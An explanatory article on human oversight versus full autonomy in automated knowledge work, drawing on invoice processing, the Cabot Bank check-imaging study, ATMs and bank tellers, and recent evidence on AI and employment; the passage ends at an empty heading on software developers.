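# Human Oversight and Full Autonomy in Automated Knowledge Work and AI Coding Tools

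## What human oversight and full autonomy mean at work

Human oversight of automated work means that people approve the software's actions, watch it run or check the outcome. A system has full autonomy when nobody does any of these things. Businesses have had to decide how much oversight to keep ever since they began using computers for back-office work. AI agents, which are programs built on language models, have made this decision harder because they can plan a task and carry it out over many steps, operating other software as they do. Banks, hospitals, call centres and software companies all face the decision. Software companies' coding tools, for example, can edit files and run commands with or without a developer watching.

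### One invoice, four arrangements

Before a company pays a supplier's invoice, someone has to read it, match it to an order, decide whether the company owes the sum and instruct the bank. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists what an invoice can contain, from tax identifiers and line items to discounts and payment terms, and points out that reading errors of the same size on the page have very different consequences. A wrong letter in a description is usually harmless, but reading "1,250.00" as "12,500.00" sends the supplier ten times the right amount.

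Suppose the company buys software for this job and keeps its accounts clerk. Under *approval*, the software proposes each step and waits for the clerk to confirm the figures, then the match, then the payment. Under *monitoring*, the software works through the steps while the clerk follows on a screen and can interrupt, which protects the company only if the clerk notices a problem before the transfer goes through. Under *review*, the software finishes the job and places the payment in a batch that the bank releases in the evening. The clerk checks the batch in the afternoon, because after the release the company can only ask for the money back.

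All of these are human-supervised systems. If the software takes every invoice from inbox to bank transfer without a clerk, the system is fully autonomous. A system can also combine the two. For example, the software can pay most invoices alone and pass the exceptions to a clerk. Exceptions are cases the software cannot settle, such as a bill with no matching order.

People can also exert control before the work starts, for instance by capping how much the software may spend. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers talked a good deal about setting limits in advance, joint planning and reviewing the finished code, but most of them rarely watched agents in real time. Twelve of the 17 worked at the interviewers' own company, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

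### What a system can do, what it may do, and who answers for it

Capability is how well the software performs, such as how often it reads the total correctly. Autonomy is how much it may do without asking. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a decision its developers make, separate from its capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

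Removing the clerk who approves payments does not remove the company's responsibility for them. If the software pays a fraudster, the company loses the money, and someone there, perhaps the finance director, has to explain why the software could pay unchecked. Better software does not remove that duty either. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a test of AI tools on financial documents, treats a recorded human sign-off as a property of the firm's controls, which no measurement of the output can supply. The reverse problem is worse, because a clerk who clicks "approve" several hundred times a day may be held responsible for errors that nobody could have spotted at that pace.

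### Levels of automation

Engineers began grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. A single scale poorly describes a system that automates one part of a task heavily and another part hardly at all.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Invoice software, for example, might read a document (acquisition) and match it to an order (analysis) by itself, but only recommend a decision and leave the payment to a clerk. The three argue that designers should choose the level for each function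 by considering first how it affects the performance of the people involved, then how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad decision would be. Human performance comes first because, in their account, automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them, and can give them new coordination work.

Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user. The last column below applies their five levels to the invoice.

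| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Paying the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk does the job and has the software look up the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles the tax while the software matches line items |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The software runs the job and asks how to treat a disputed discount |
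| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and consents to consequential actions | The software pays alone but stops for consent above a set sum |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch everything off | The software pays everything |

The approver role ranks high, at level 4, because the agent stops only at selected points. An agent that needs consent for every step has far less autonomy. The scale also covers little of what happens after the agent finishes. In Feng and colleagues' running example, the level 5 agent writes a complete research report without help, but a user who reads the report before relying on it is still overseeing the result.

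The paper's proposal for measuring autonomy is less convincing than its levels. Evaluators would give the agent a task with no help, add human involvement round by round until it reaches a target score, and assign the level based on the help it needed. But the help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, which the levels are meant to keep separate from autonomy.

"Fully autonomous" also has a narrower meaning. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits that people set beforehand. Under this definition, a coding agent might come close to full autonomy even with its user present, while invoice software that follows a fixed routine would not qualify even if it ran unattended.

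### Replacing a task is not replacing a job

Augmentation makes a worker more productive at a task the worker still does, while replacement hands the task to the machine. Invoice software augments a clerk's checking if it highlights suspicious totals so the clerk can work faster, and it replaces the clerk's typing if it enters the figures into the ledger. The clerk may still have suppliers to call and disputes to settle. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites a 2018 study by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, which examined 950 occupations and found none where machine learning could do every task. Machines have improved a great deal since then, but the finding still shows why a list of automated tasks is a poor guide to the number of lost jobs.

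Employment in a job depends on the total hours of work, which equal the amount of output times the hours each unit takes. Suppose a clerk who processes invoices spends 40 percent of the time typing, and software takes over the typing. Each invoice now needs 60 percent of the labour it did before, so employment holds steady only if the number of invoices rises by two-thirds. That probably won't happen, because companies don't buy more supplies just because paying for them has become easier.

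By contrast, Brynjolfsson recounts that jet engines hugely increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, yet demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots rose. The outcome depends on how much the savings lower prices, how strongly customers respond, and whether workers take on new tasks in the time they gain.

A tool described as augmenting workers can still reduce how many of them a company needs. If it makes clerks twice as fast and the number of invoices stays the same, the company needs half as many clerks.

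### When a human check pays

A check costs money whether or not it finds anything. It is worth making when

p × d × L > c + w

Here p is the chance that the item contains an error, and d is the chance that the checker catches the error if there is one. L is the loss avoided by catching it, which is the damage the error would do if it went through minus the cost of fixing it. On the other side, c is the cost of the checker's time and w is the cost of the delay.

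If 2 percent of invoices contain an error, a clerk catches four errors in five, and each catch avoids a $400 loss, then checking an invoice is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × $400, or $6.40. The check is worthwhile if it costs $2 in the clerk's time and 50 cents in delay. If better software cuts the error rate to half a percent, the benefit falls to $1.60 and the check loses money. At that lower error rate, the check is still worth $160 on an invoice where a mistake would cost $40,000. This is why it is common sense to let small payments through and hold large ones.

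Error rates are hard to know in advance because they vary sharply between tasks that look alike. In Ahuja's tests, the tools extracted fixed fields from fund documents without a mistake, but got about a fifth of the answers wrong when they had to reconcile a balance with a list of transactions. Those documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. A firm also needs to know which items are doubtful. When the tools gave no confidence scores, reviewers had to check all of the output because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring sources and a confidence score cut the share that needed checking to 49 percent, and the remaining errors stayed within 1 percent in 17 of 20 configurations. Selective automation, which leaves high-confidence cases to the machine and the rest to people, depends on such scores.

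The value of d is not constant either. It rises with effort and falls with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many mostly harmless requests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of effort, with an AI model as the checker. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check of nine lookups caught every planted error, so it saved time on average once the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent (27 minutes divided by 600). A single lookup caught only 32 percent of errors, but a partial check like this can be better than either a full check or none. At a 4.5 percent error rate, checking everything and checking nothing both take an expected 27 minutes per draft, while one lookup takes about 21, including the time lost to errors it misses.

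The delay term is the most likely to be left at zero. *Queue & AI* (2026) models it as a queue for the reviewer's attention. Suppose r minutes of review leave a fraction e^(−κr) of errors uncaught, where κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds them. If an uncaught error causes a loss of K, and each minute of review causes a loss of θ by delaying other work, review is worth starting only when the chance of error exceeds θ/(κK). More review lengthens the queue, which raises θ and therefore the threshold, so a draft worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when it is long.

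The simple rule leaves out the errors that checkers introduce. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, weigh false alarms as well as misses, for both the human and the machine. Lonkar proposes that firms record how often reviewers change a correct output, along with the errors they fix, the errors they miss and the cases they escalate. If needless changes are common, their cost should be included with c and w on the right-hand side of the rule.

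### For and against full autonomy

The rule helps a firm with one task at a time. The larger dispute is whether people should remain in the work at all, and part of it concerns whose losses count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, 2026) argues that the cost of automating falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying stays high because it takes human time. A company can then gain by running systems nobody has checked, the paper argues, even as the risk to everyone else grows.

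Brynjolfsson's case for augmenting workers instead of replacing them concerns power as much as output. He grants that both approaches raise productivity. But workers who are essential to production can insist on a share of the gains, whereas people living on redistribution depend on whoever controls the machines. He also thinks replacement is the less ambitious goal. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most value since then has come from new goods and services. He thinks the market will not correct the balance by itself, partly because governments favour replacement. In 2021, for example, the top US federal tax rate was 37 percent on labour income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

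Mitchell and colleagues argue against full autonomy on safety grounds. They review fourteen values, including privacy, security and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users cede control. Small errors compound over many steps, and an agent that writes its own code can cause breaches its developers never foresaw. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people caught the mistake by comparing warning systems. They recommend semi-autonomous agents instead, which keep some of the benefits and leave a person able to refuse an action. The analysis draws on research literature and product marketing rather than measured failure rates, so it better supports the claim that risk grows with autonomy than any estimate of how much. That claim also has exceptions, since Feng and colleagues note that human intervention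 could make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that society cannot choose between human oversight and full autonomy, because full automation is coming either way. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in the answer. Their first premise is that technologies arrive when their prerequisites do, regardless of who is working on them. For example, Hall and Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They add that societies can forgo a technology only when a decent substitute exists, and that this is why restrictions held back nuclear power but not nuclear weapons. They argue that full automation has no such substitute. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner to use it in each room, whereas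 a thousand robots that work alone could clean a thousand rooms. They welcome full automation because they expect it to bring abundance and longer lives.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) calls this determinism and replies that societies can speed up some technologies relative to others. The room-cleaning example does show why a person in the loop limits scale, but that limit may still be worth accepting, depending on what the person catches and how much harm a failure would do. Brynjolfsson accepts that the proceeds of a fully automated economy could, in principle, be shared widely, but he thinks changes to taxes and training could steer businesses towards augmentation. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will augment workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, but they think any such barrier would only delay full automation.

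## Check processing at a large American bank, 1988 to 1998

A bank that accepts a paper check has to record the amount, confirm that the checks in a deposit add up to the total on the deposit slip, credit the customer and collect the money from the bank whose customer wrote the check. Most checks go through without trouble, but a few need a decision, for instance because the account is empty or the writer has asked the bank to stop payment. In the 1990s a large American bank introduced the same new technology for both kinds of work, which were done on different floors of the same building. One broad job became three narrow ones for the clerks who processed ordinary deposits downstairs, while several narrow jobs became one broad one for the clerks who handled exceptions upstairs.

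In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) call the bank they studied "Cabot Bank" and place it among the 20 largest in the United States. They began in April 1998 by interviewing the vice-president who ran both departments and two senior managers. Over the next 15 months they held 25 interviews with clerks, supervisors and managers, including six people who had worked in one of the departments for more than 20 years. They also watched about ten hours of work on each floor and obtained management's records of wages and productivity.

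The technology had arrived in 1994, so the study's description of the old jobs relies on memories, bank records and trade journals. Workers' recollections of their pay matched the bank's figures, but nobody outside management could confirm the productivity numbers. The study also covers only one bank, with no similar department that went without the technology for comparison. It shows in detail how the jobs changed, but it cannot cleanly separate the technology's effects from those of the many other changes at Cabot, such as the acquisitions of smaller banks that helped raise the daily volume from 1 million checks in 1988 to 2.8 million in 1998.

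### Downstairs: one check, before and after

In 1988 a bundle of several hundred checks, such as one from a K-Mart store, went to a proof machine operator, who removed the staples and paper clips and turned all the checks to face the same way. She typed the amount of each check and compared the total with K-Mart's deposit slip. If the figures disagreed, she looked for a typing error, a mistake in the store's list or a missing check. A machine then sorted the checks by the account numbers printed on them in magnetic ink, a technique dating from the 1950s.

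One person did all these tasks even though they call for different skills. Autor and colleagues suspect that the bank kept the tasks together because carrying paper from desk to desk was expensive.

Check imaging removed that expense. A high-speed camera photographed both sides of each check as it passed through the sorter, and any authorised employee could then open the picture on a computer. The bank also installed software that read the amounts from the pictures.

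Under the new arrangement, a preparer removes the staples and feeds the K-Mart check into the sorter, where the software tries to read the amount. In 1999 it succeeded with about 57 percent of checks. When it fails, the picture goes to a high-speed keyer, who types the amount from the numerals. A keyer who is unsure sends the picture to a low-speed keyer, who looks at the whole check and compares the numerals with the amount written in words. The computer then compares the deposit with its slip, and an image balancer investigates any mismatch on screen.

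| Task | Who did it in 1988 | Who did it in 1998 | Hourly pay in 1998 | Workers per million checks in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove staples, face checks the same way | Proof machine operator | Check preparer | $9.51 | 16 |
| Enter legible amounts | Proof machine operator | Software | – | – |
| Decipher and enter the other amounts | Proof machine operator | Keyer | $10 plus bonus | 15 |
| Balance the deposit | Proof machine operator | Image balancer | $11.00 | 22 |

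Reading software can reject an amount that it had read correctly, which wastes a keyer's time, or accept a wrong amount, which costs more because someone has to trace and correct the error later. Cabot adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of processing. Such selective automation can save money even when people still handle a large share of the cases. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a check reader that read 50 percent of a natural mix of checks correctly, rejected 49 percent and got 1 percent wrong. They considered this economically viable.

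A 1 percent error rate would still mean 28,000 wrong amounts a day at Cabot's volume. The deposit slip offers some protection because the customer has worked out the total independently. In a deposit of several checks, a misread amount will normally make the sum of the checks differ from the total on the slip, so an image balancer can find the error without inspecting every reading.

The number of workers per million checks fell 21 percent, from 67 to 53. This reduction was much smaller than the share of amounts the software could read, because the staples, bad handwriting and unbalanced deposits remained. Headcount still rose from 67 to 148 as the volume of checks nearly tripled. At the 1988 rate, the bank would have needed about 188 people.

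Cabot avoided layoffs because it grew, but its growth does not show that automation created jobs. Cabot was taking over other banks' customers while Americans wrote fewer checks. FedSmith (2004), a news site for US federal employees, put the number of checks at about 50 billion in 1995 and 42 billion in 2000. Some of Cabot's new positions probably replaced positions at the banks it bought.

Pay downstairs also became more unequal. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), the Boston Fed's plain-language version of the study, puts preparers' pay about 5 percent below what proof machine operators had earned and image balancers' about 10 percent above. Most of the old operators managed the move to image balancing, with 36 hours of classroom training and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. The best keyers earned the most, at $13.50 an hour including a bonus for speed and accuracy. But keyers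 had work only because the software failed on so many checks, and as the software improved, Cabot needed fewer keyers per million checks. Digital images also let banks move the work, and SunTrust was already sending images from many sites to one efficient group of keyers near Atlanta.

### Upstairs: the 3 percent that needed a decision

About 3 percent of checks went upstairs as exceptions, including overdrafts, stop-payment orders, checks on closed accounts, suspected frauds and checks large enough to require a signature comparison. Customer-support chatbots that pass difficult conversations to staff work in basically the same way.

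Before the change, Cabot divided this work by type of exception. A clerk who verified signatures found the customer's signature card in a file, compared it with the check and filled in a form if the signatures looked different. The check might then pass through three or four levels before it reached someone with the authority to decide. Other clerks handled only stop payments or only overdrafts, and all of them spent much of the day searching for paper records.

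The arrangement worked badly when one customer caused several exceptions. Some customers who were short of cash wrote checks to their creditors and then ordered the bank to stop payment. One large check could involve a stop payment, an overdraft and a signature comparison, so three clerks would look for the same check and each would see only part of the problem. The bank might wrongly charge the customer both stop-payment and overdraft fees. If the customer complained at a branch, the staff there could call nobody upstairs who knew the whole case.

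The vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", and managers asked the clerks in focus groups what they would change. The clerks agreed on dividing the work by customer account, so that one person would handle every exception on an account. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order could then anticipate the false overdraft that might follow. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training, half of it on the job.

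Managers planned the new arrangement with imaging in mind but started it while the clerks still used paper. Before the change, 650 workers handled 65,000 exceptions a day. By the end of 1995, with the work regrouped but imaging not yet in use upstairs, 530 workers could handle the same number. A year later, with imaging, 470 could. Output per worker rose from 100 exceptions a day to about 123, and then to about 138.

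Downstairs, by comparison, the bank had one worker for roughly every 19,000 checks. The bank therefore employed more than three times as many people to handle a small share of the checks as it did in the core jobs in deposit processing. The share of cases that software can handle is a poor guide to how much a firm will save by automating, because the remaining cases may take up most of the labour.

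Autor and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the productivity gain upstairs to reorganisation, which accounted for 120 of the 180 positions saved, and the other third to imaging. The split depends partly on the order of events, because both changes reduced the time clerks spent looking for paper. Regrouping meant fewer people searched for the same check, and imaging made each search quick. If imaging had come first, it would probably have produced some of the savings that the study attributes to reorganisation. The prospect of imaging may also have been why managers reorganised at all.

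Imaging augmented the work of the clerks who remained, but the bank needed 28 percent fewer clerks for the same workload. It made the reduction without layoffs because about 30 percent of the staff had been leaving each year. High school graduates had held almost all of the lost positions. The 28 percent figure does not reflect the department's final size, because a later acquisition brought in more exceptions and more staff.

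The new job paid better. Lower-level clerks had averaged $10.64 an hour before the change, and the whole unit averaged $13.50 in 1998, both in 1998 dollars. Managers also put a larger share of staff, 35 percent rather than 20, in posts that required initiative, independent work or supervising others. They could train clerks to use the computers, but found it harder to teach them how one exception might affect another. They began asking applicants to describe problems they had solved. This new process favoured college graduates, whom the department had not previously recruited, so people like the earlier clerks could not necessarily get the better job.

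### How much did the managers choose?

Autor and colleagues argue that computers take over the tasks that programmers can specify, and that managers then decide, at least in the short run, how to group the remaining tasks into jobs. One manager told them that some other banks had installed imaging but kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Cabot's experience also supports the claim, because the broader job had worked with paper checks before imaging arrived.

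The contrast between Cabot's two floors is weaker evidence than it appears. The same vice-president ran both, so a difference in management philosophy cannot easily explain why they diverged, but the nature of the work probably can. Someone who balances a deposit gains nothing from having removed its staples, whereas a clerk who knows about a stop-payment order will make a better decision about an overdraft on the same account. Imaging made it easy to pass a check between desks, but the image did not show what the last clerk had learned about the customer. Managers downstairs also had less to decide, because they adopted the equipment vendor's standard set of jobs and had to follow regulations on returning paper checks.

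*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar trade-off into a mathematical model of AI at work. A broad job costs more in wages because the worker needs more skills, while dividing the work creates hand-offs between people. AI can reduce both costs, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Cabot fits the model well, since jobs narrowed where hand-offs became cheap and pay rose where the job broadened. But the firm in the model always picks the cheapest arrangement, so the model can't account for a vice-president who wants the work to be interesting.

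There is little recent evidence on how AI is regrouping tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related job postings asked for slightly more tasks than others and more often combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together. These postings show what clients want from freelancers, but little about how a firm would redesign its employees' jobs.

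Autor and colleagues caution that competition may eventually push every bank towards the most efficient design, if there is one. They suspected that Cabot's broad job would win but thought it too early to know. The staffing figures seem to support this strongly, the wage figures less so. At the rates above, 650 clerks cost $6,916 an hour and 470 cost $6,345, a saving of only 8 percent. The true saving was larger, because the earlier rate leaves out the better-paid staff. Still, higher pay offset part of the saving from employing fewer clerks, so a rival with narrow jobs and low wages might have survived for some time.

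Competition had also been slow to force the change at Cabot. Regrouping the work required no new equipment, but managers had not considered it in the late 1980s, when they were busy absorbing other banks. When competition takes years to force a change, managers' choices in the meantime have consequences for the people who work under them.

Neither job design could survive intact in the longer run, because Americans largely stopped writing checks. When the study came out, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected the number of checks to grow by 1 percent a year for 15 years. Instead it fell to 9.2 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. A rule change also reduced the need to transport checks. Under a law known as Check 21, Digital Transactions explains, banks must accept printed images of the originals for settlement. Between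 late 2003 and 2010, the Federal Reserve reduced the number of its offices processing paper checks from 45 to one and cut staff. Autor and colleagues had foreseen that a rule change of this kind would eliminate the jobs of people who packed checks for transport.

### Explicit rules and learned systems

The study explains the division of labour at Cabot by what computers could do. A computer could perform a task only if a programmer could describe it completely as a series of "if-then-do" instructions, with an action for every contingency. That excluded tasks that people do without being able to explain how, such as removing a staple or gaining a customer's trust. It also excluded problems the programmer had not anticipated, because the program would have no instructions for handling them.

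Under this account, tasks that are easy for people can be hard for computers, which explains why the lowest-paid job downstairs survived alongside the ones that required problem-solving. The account works less well for the task that Cabot did automate. Nobody can write complete rules for recognising a handwritten 7. Le Cun and colleagues instead built their check reader with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and trained it on 500,000 images of characters. A bank put the reader into service in June 1996, before the Cabot interviews began. Autor and colleagues do not say how Cabot's software recognised digits, and they mention neural networks only in a footnote, as an exception to their account.

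Learned systems have since made that exception the usual case. Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI can acquire the unspoken knowledge that older programs lacked, and Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI has "arguably overcome" the old limit. Software can now hold a conversation or write a program without anyone spelling out the steps. Some of the old clerical work has still proved difficult. In Ahuja's tests, AI tools often got reconciliations wrong, and those reconciliations are similar to the work that Cabot's image balancers did.

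Learned systems also change how exceptions reach people. A rule-based program often stops when no rule applies, and the case goes to a clerk. A learned system can produce a plausible answer even when a case is unlike any it was trained on, so someone has to keep measuring how often its confident answers are wrong.

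## Bank tellers, bookkeepers and the long-run effect on jobs

Cabot's clerks avoided layoffs in the 1990s mainly because their bank was growing. A whole occupation can also grow while machines take over its tasks, and American bank tellers are the usual example. The United States had more tellers in 2002 than in 1985, although banks installed almost 300,000 cash machines in between. The number of tellers has since fallen far below its 1985 level, but columnists still cite the earlier growth as evidence that automation creates jobs.

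### More machines and more tellers

Cash machines (ATMs) hand out money, accept deposits and show balances, so they took over some of tellers' most common tasks. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, studied why teller jobs remained. Econlife (2015), an economics blog, reports from his work that the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

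Bessen's explanation is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. According to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, the average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) argues that technology moves workers into new kinds of work more than it eliminates the need for them. Tellers, for example, spent less time counting cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

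Together, the two well-known figures imply a fall in the number of urban tellers. A bank with 100 urban branches and 20 tellers in each employs 2,000. If it grows to 143 branches with 13 tellers each, it employs 1,859, which is 7 percent fewer, and it would need 154 branches to get back to 2,000. The national total could still have risen, because these figures cover only urban branches. But the Conversable Economist (2015), another blog, notes that Bessen assembled the data from scattered sources, so a 5 percent rise in tellers over 17 years is close to no change. Total US employment grew by about 27 percent over those years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

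In remarks quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen gives two other reasons banks wanted more branches: deregulation and marketing. He nevertheless concludes that "the labor-saving technology actually created more jobs". The urban figures don't support this. If ATMs caused all the growth in branches, the bank in the example still lost 141 teller jobs because of them. If the growth would have happened anyway, the bank would have had 2,860 tellers without ATMs, so the machines eliminated about 1,000 jobs.

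The second figure is probably closer to the truth. If tellers' pay made up 30 percent of the cost of running a branch, cutting tellers by 35 percent would reduce that cost by about a tenth. It is hard to believe that this saving alone led banks to open 43 percent more branches.

### Why an occupation can grow and then shrink

Economists measure how strongly customers respond to a lower price with the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price drops by 1 percent. Suppose labour is the only cost, and each unit of output takes h hours. If the price falls in line with h, then total hours of work are proportional to

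h^(1−ε)

If a machine halves the hours per unit, total hours rise by 41 percent when ε is 1.5 and fall by 29 percent when ε is 0.5. In practice, labour is only part of the cost, so the price falls by a smaller percentage than the hours per unit, and demand must respond more strongly to keep employment steady.

Bessen's favourite example is weaving. In the nineteenth century, power looms and later improvements cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98 percent, yet the number of weavers in American mills grew, so output must have risen more than fiftyfold. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned few clothes, and they bought far more as it became cheaper. Once most people had plenty, further price cuts sold little extra cloth, and labour-saving improvements began to reduce the number of jobs. A few decades of rising employment are therefore weak evidence about what will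 happen in later decades.

Tellers seem to have gone through a similar change. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts their number at about 600,000 by 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated about 500,000 in 2016 and about 350,000 in 2022. These counts do not all use the same method, but the fall is much too large for that to explain it.

The early decline in teller jobs came from banks employing fewer tellers in each branch, not from a shortage of branches. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 18 percent more branches in 2017 than in 2000, and slightly more than in 2007. It presented tellers as having survived the ATM, but the number per branch was already falling by then. Later, banks also closed many branches while continuing to reduce the number of tellers in each.

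The most likely cause is banking by phone and computer, which replaces a whole visit to the bank rather than just the part an ATM handles. Check 21 made it practical for customers to deposit a check by photographing it. Card payments and direct deposit of wages reduced the need for cash, and bank mergers after the 2008 financial crisis made some branches redundant. These changes happened over the same years, so employment totals cannot show how much each contributed.

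### Spreadsheets, bookkeepers and accountants

Automation can also shrink one occupation while a related one grows. VisiCalc, the first widely used spreadsheet program, went on sale in 1979. Before then, someone who changed one assumption in a paper budget had to rework every figure that depended on it. VisiCalc did this in seconds. It replaced much of the adding and copying that clerks did, and it let accountants and analysts compare a dozen versions of a budget in the time one had taken. Because these comparisons now took less work, managers asked for more of them.

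Data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, fit this account. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from about 2 million in 1983 to 1.7 million in 2000 and 1.3 million in 2010. Over the same period, the number of accountants and auditors rose from 1.1 million to 1.6 million, with almost all of the growth before 2000. Financial analysts are harder to track because the survey originally grouped most of them with other financial officers. The Bureau's separate estimates show an increase from about 145,000 analysts in 2000 to 250,000 in 2008.

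Those estimates, which rely mainly on reports from employers, show about 2 million clerks in both 2000 and 2008, and a fall to between 1.6 and 1.7 million only by the early 2020s. Employers and workers may describe the same job differently, and the employers' figures count someone with two part-time jobs twice. Both series show the number of accountants rising relative to clerks, but they differ by more than a decade on when the clerks' decline began. If the employers' figures are right, spreadsheets alone are unlikely to have caused the decline, and later accounting software is a more likely cause.

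Even the household figures do not show that the spreadsheet created the accounting jobs, because the economy also grew, financial rules multiplied and more people had degrees. Displaced clerks could not necessarily take the new jobs, since accountants usually need a degree.

AI may affect the same two groups unequally. Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* reports a French rating of what generative AI could do by itself, in which accounting clerks and technicians score 99 out of 100. Accounting assistants score about four times as high as finance directors, whose work calls for more experience and human contact. The economists behind the rating caution that an exposed occupation can still gain jobs if AI lowers its costs and opens new markets.

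### Patents and new job titles, 1940 to 2018

Tellers and bookkeepers are only two occupations, and people may have picked them because they make good stories. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) looked for a general pattern across the US labour market over eight decades. They asked which inventions take over a worker's tasks, which make the worker's output more valuable, and where new kinds of work come from.

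The four economists identified new work using the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which its staff use to classify the answers people write on census forms. They compared successive editions to see which titles had appeared in each decade. "Artificial intelligence specialist", for example, entered the index in 2000.

They then compared the text of patents with the official description of each occupation's tasks, and with the specialised job and industry titles listed under the occupation, which reflect its output. They treated a patent that resembled the tasks as automating, since the invention might do what the worker does, and one that resembled the titles as augmenting. For example, a machine that posts entries to a ledger would match a bookkeeper's tasks, while a new medical scanner would match the services that imaging specialists provide, and might create work for them. They counted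 the close matches to give each occupation an automation score and an augmentation score for each period.

About 60 percent of workers in 2018 were in job specialties that had not existed in 1940. Until 1980, new work appeared largely in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since then, it has appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid service jobs.

Occupations with more augmenting innovation gained more new job titles, and demand for their labour rose. Automating innovation had the opposite effect. Many occupations had plenty of both, so a simple measure of how much technology an occupation faces is a poor guide to its future. The study also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while augmentation's positive effect on demand has not grown.

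The method compares occupations with one another, so it cannot show whether technology raised or lowered the total number of jobs. It also does not follow individuals, and the people who filled the new jobs may not have been the ones who lost the old ones. It measures technology by patents, which do not show how employers used an invention and leave out unpatented inventions such as VisiCalc. The data end in 2018, before generative AI.

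### Young workers since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known attempt to track generative AI's effect on employment. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The researchers followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

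Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

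The gap came from hiring. Departures fell among young workers, and at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas they would have risen if firms had been dismissing young staff to make room for AI. Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and co-authors of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. Companies' own explanations are a poor guide, since the French Treasury warns that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

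The strongest evidence that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models, which distinguish automated use, where people hand over a whole task, from collaborative use, where they work through it with the model. Among the youngest workers, each standard deviation increase in an occupation's tendency towards automated use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Collaborative use had no such link, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly higher employment. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

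Other results weaken the case. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates' jobs, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at college. The gap is also much smaller in a large government survey, where it was about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, so the finding is better supported for office work than for the economy as a whole.

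### Software developers

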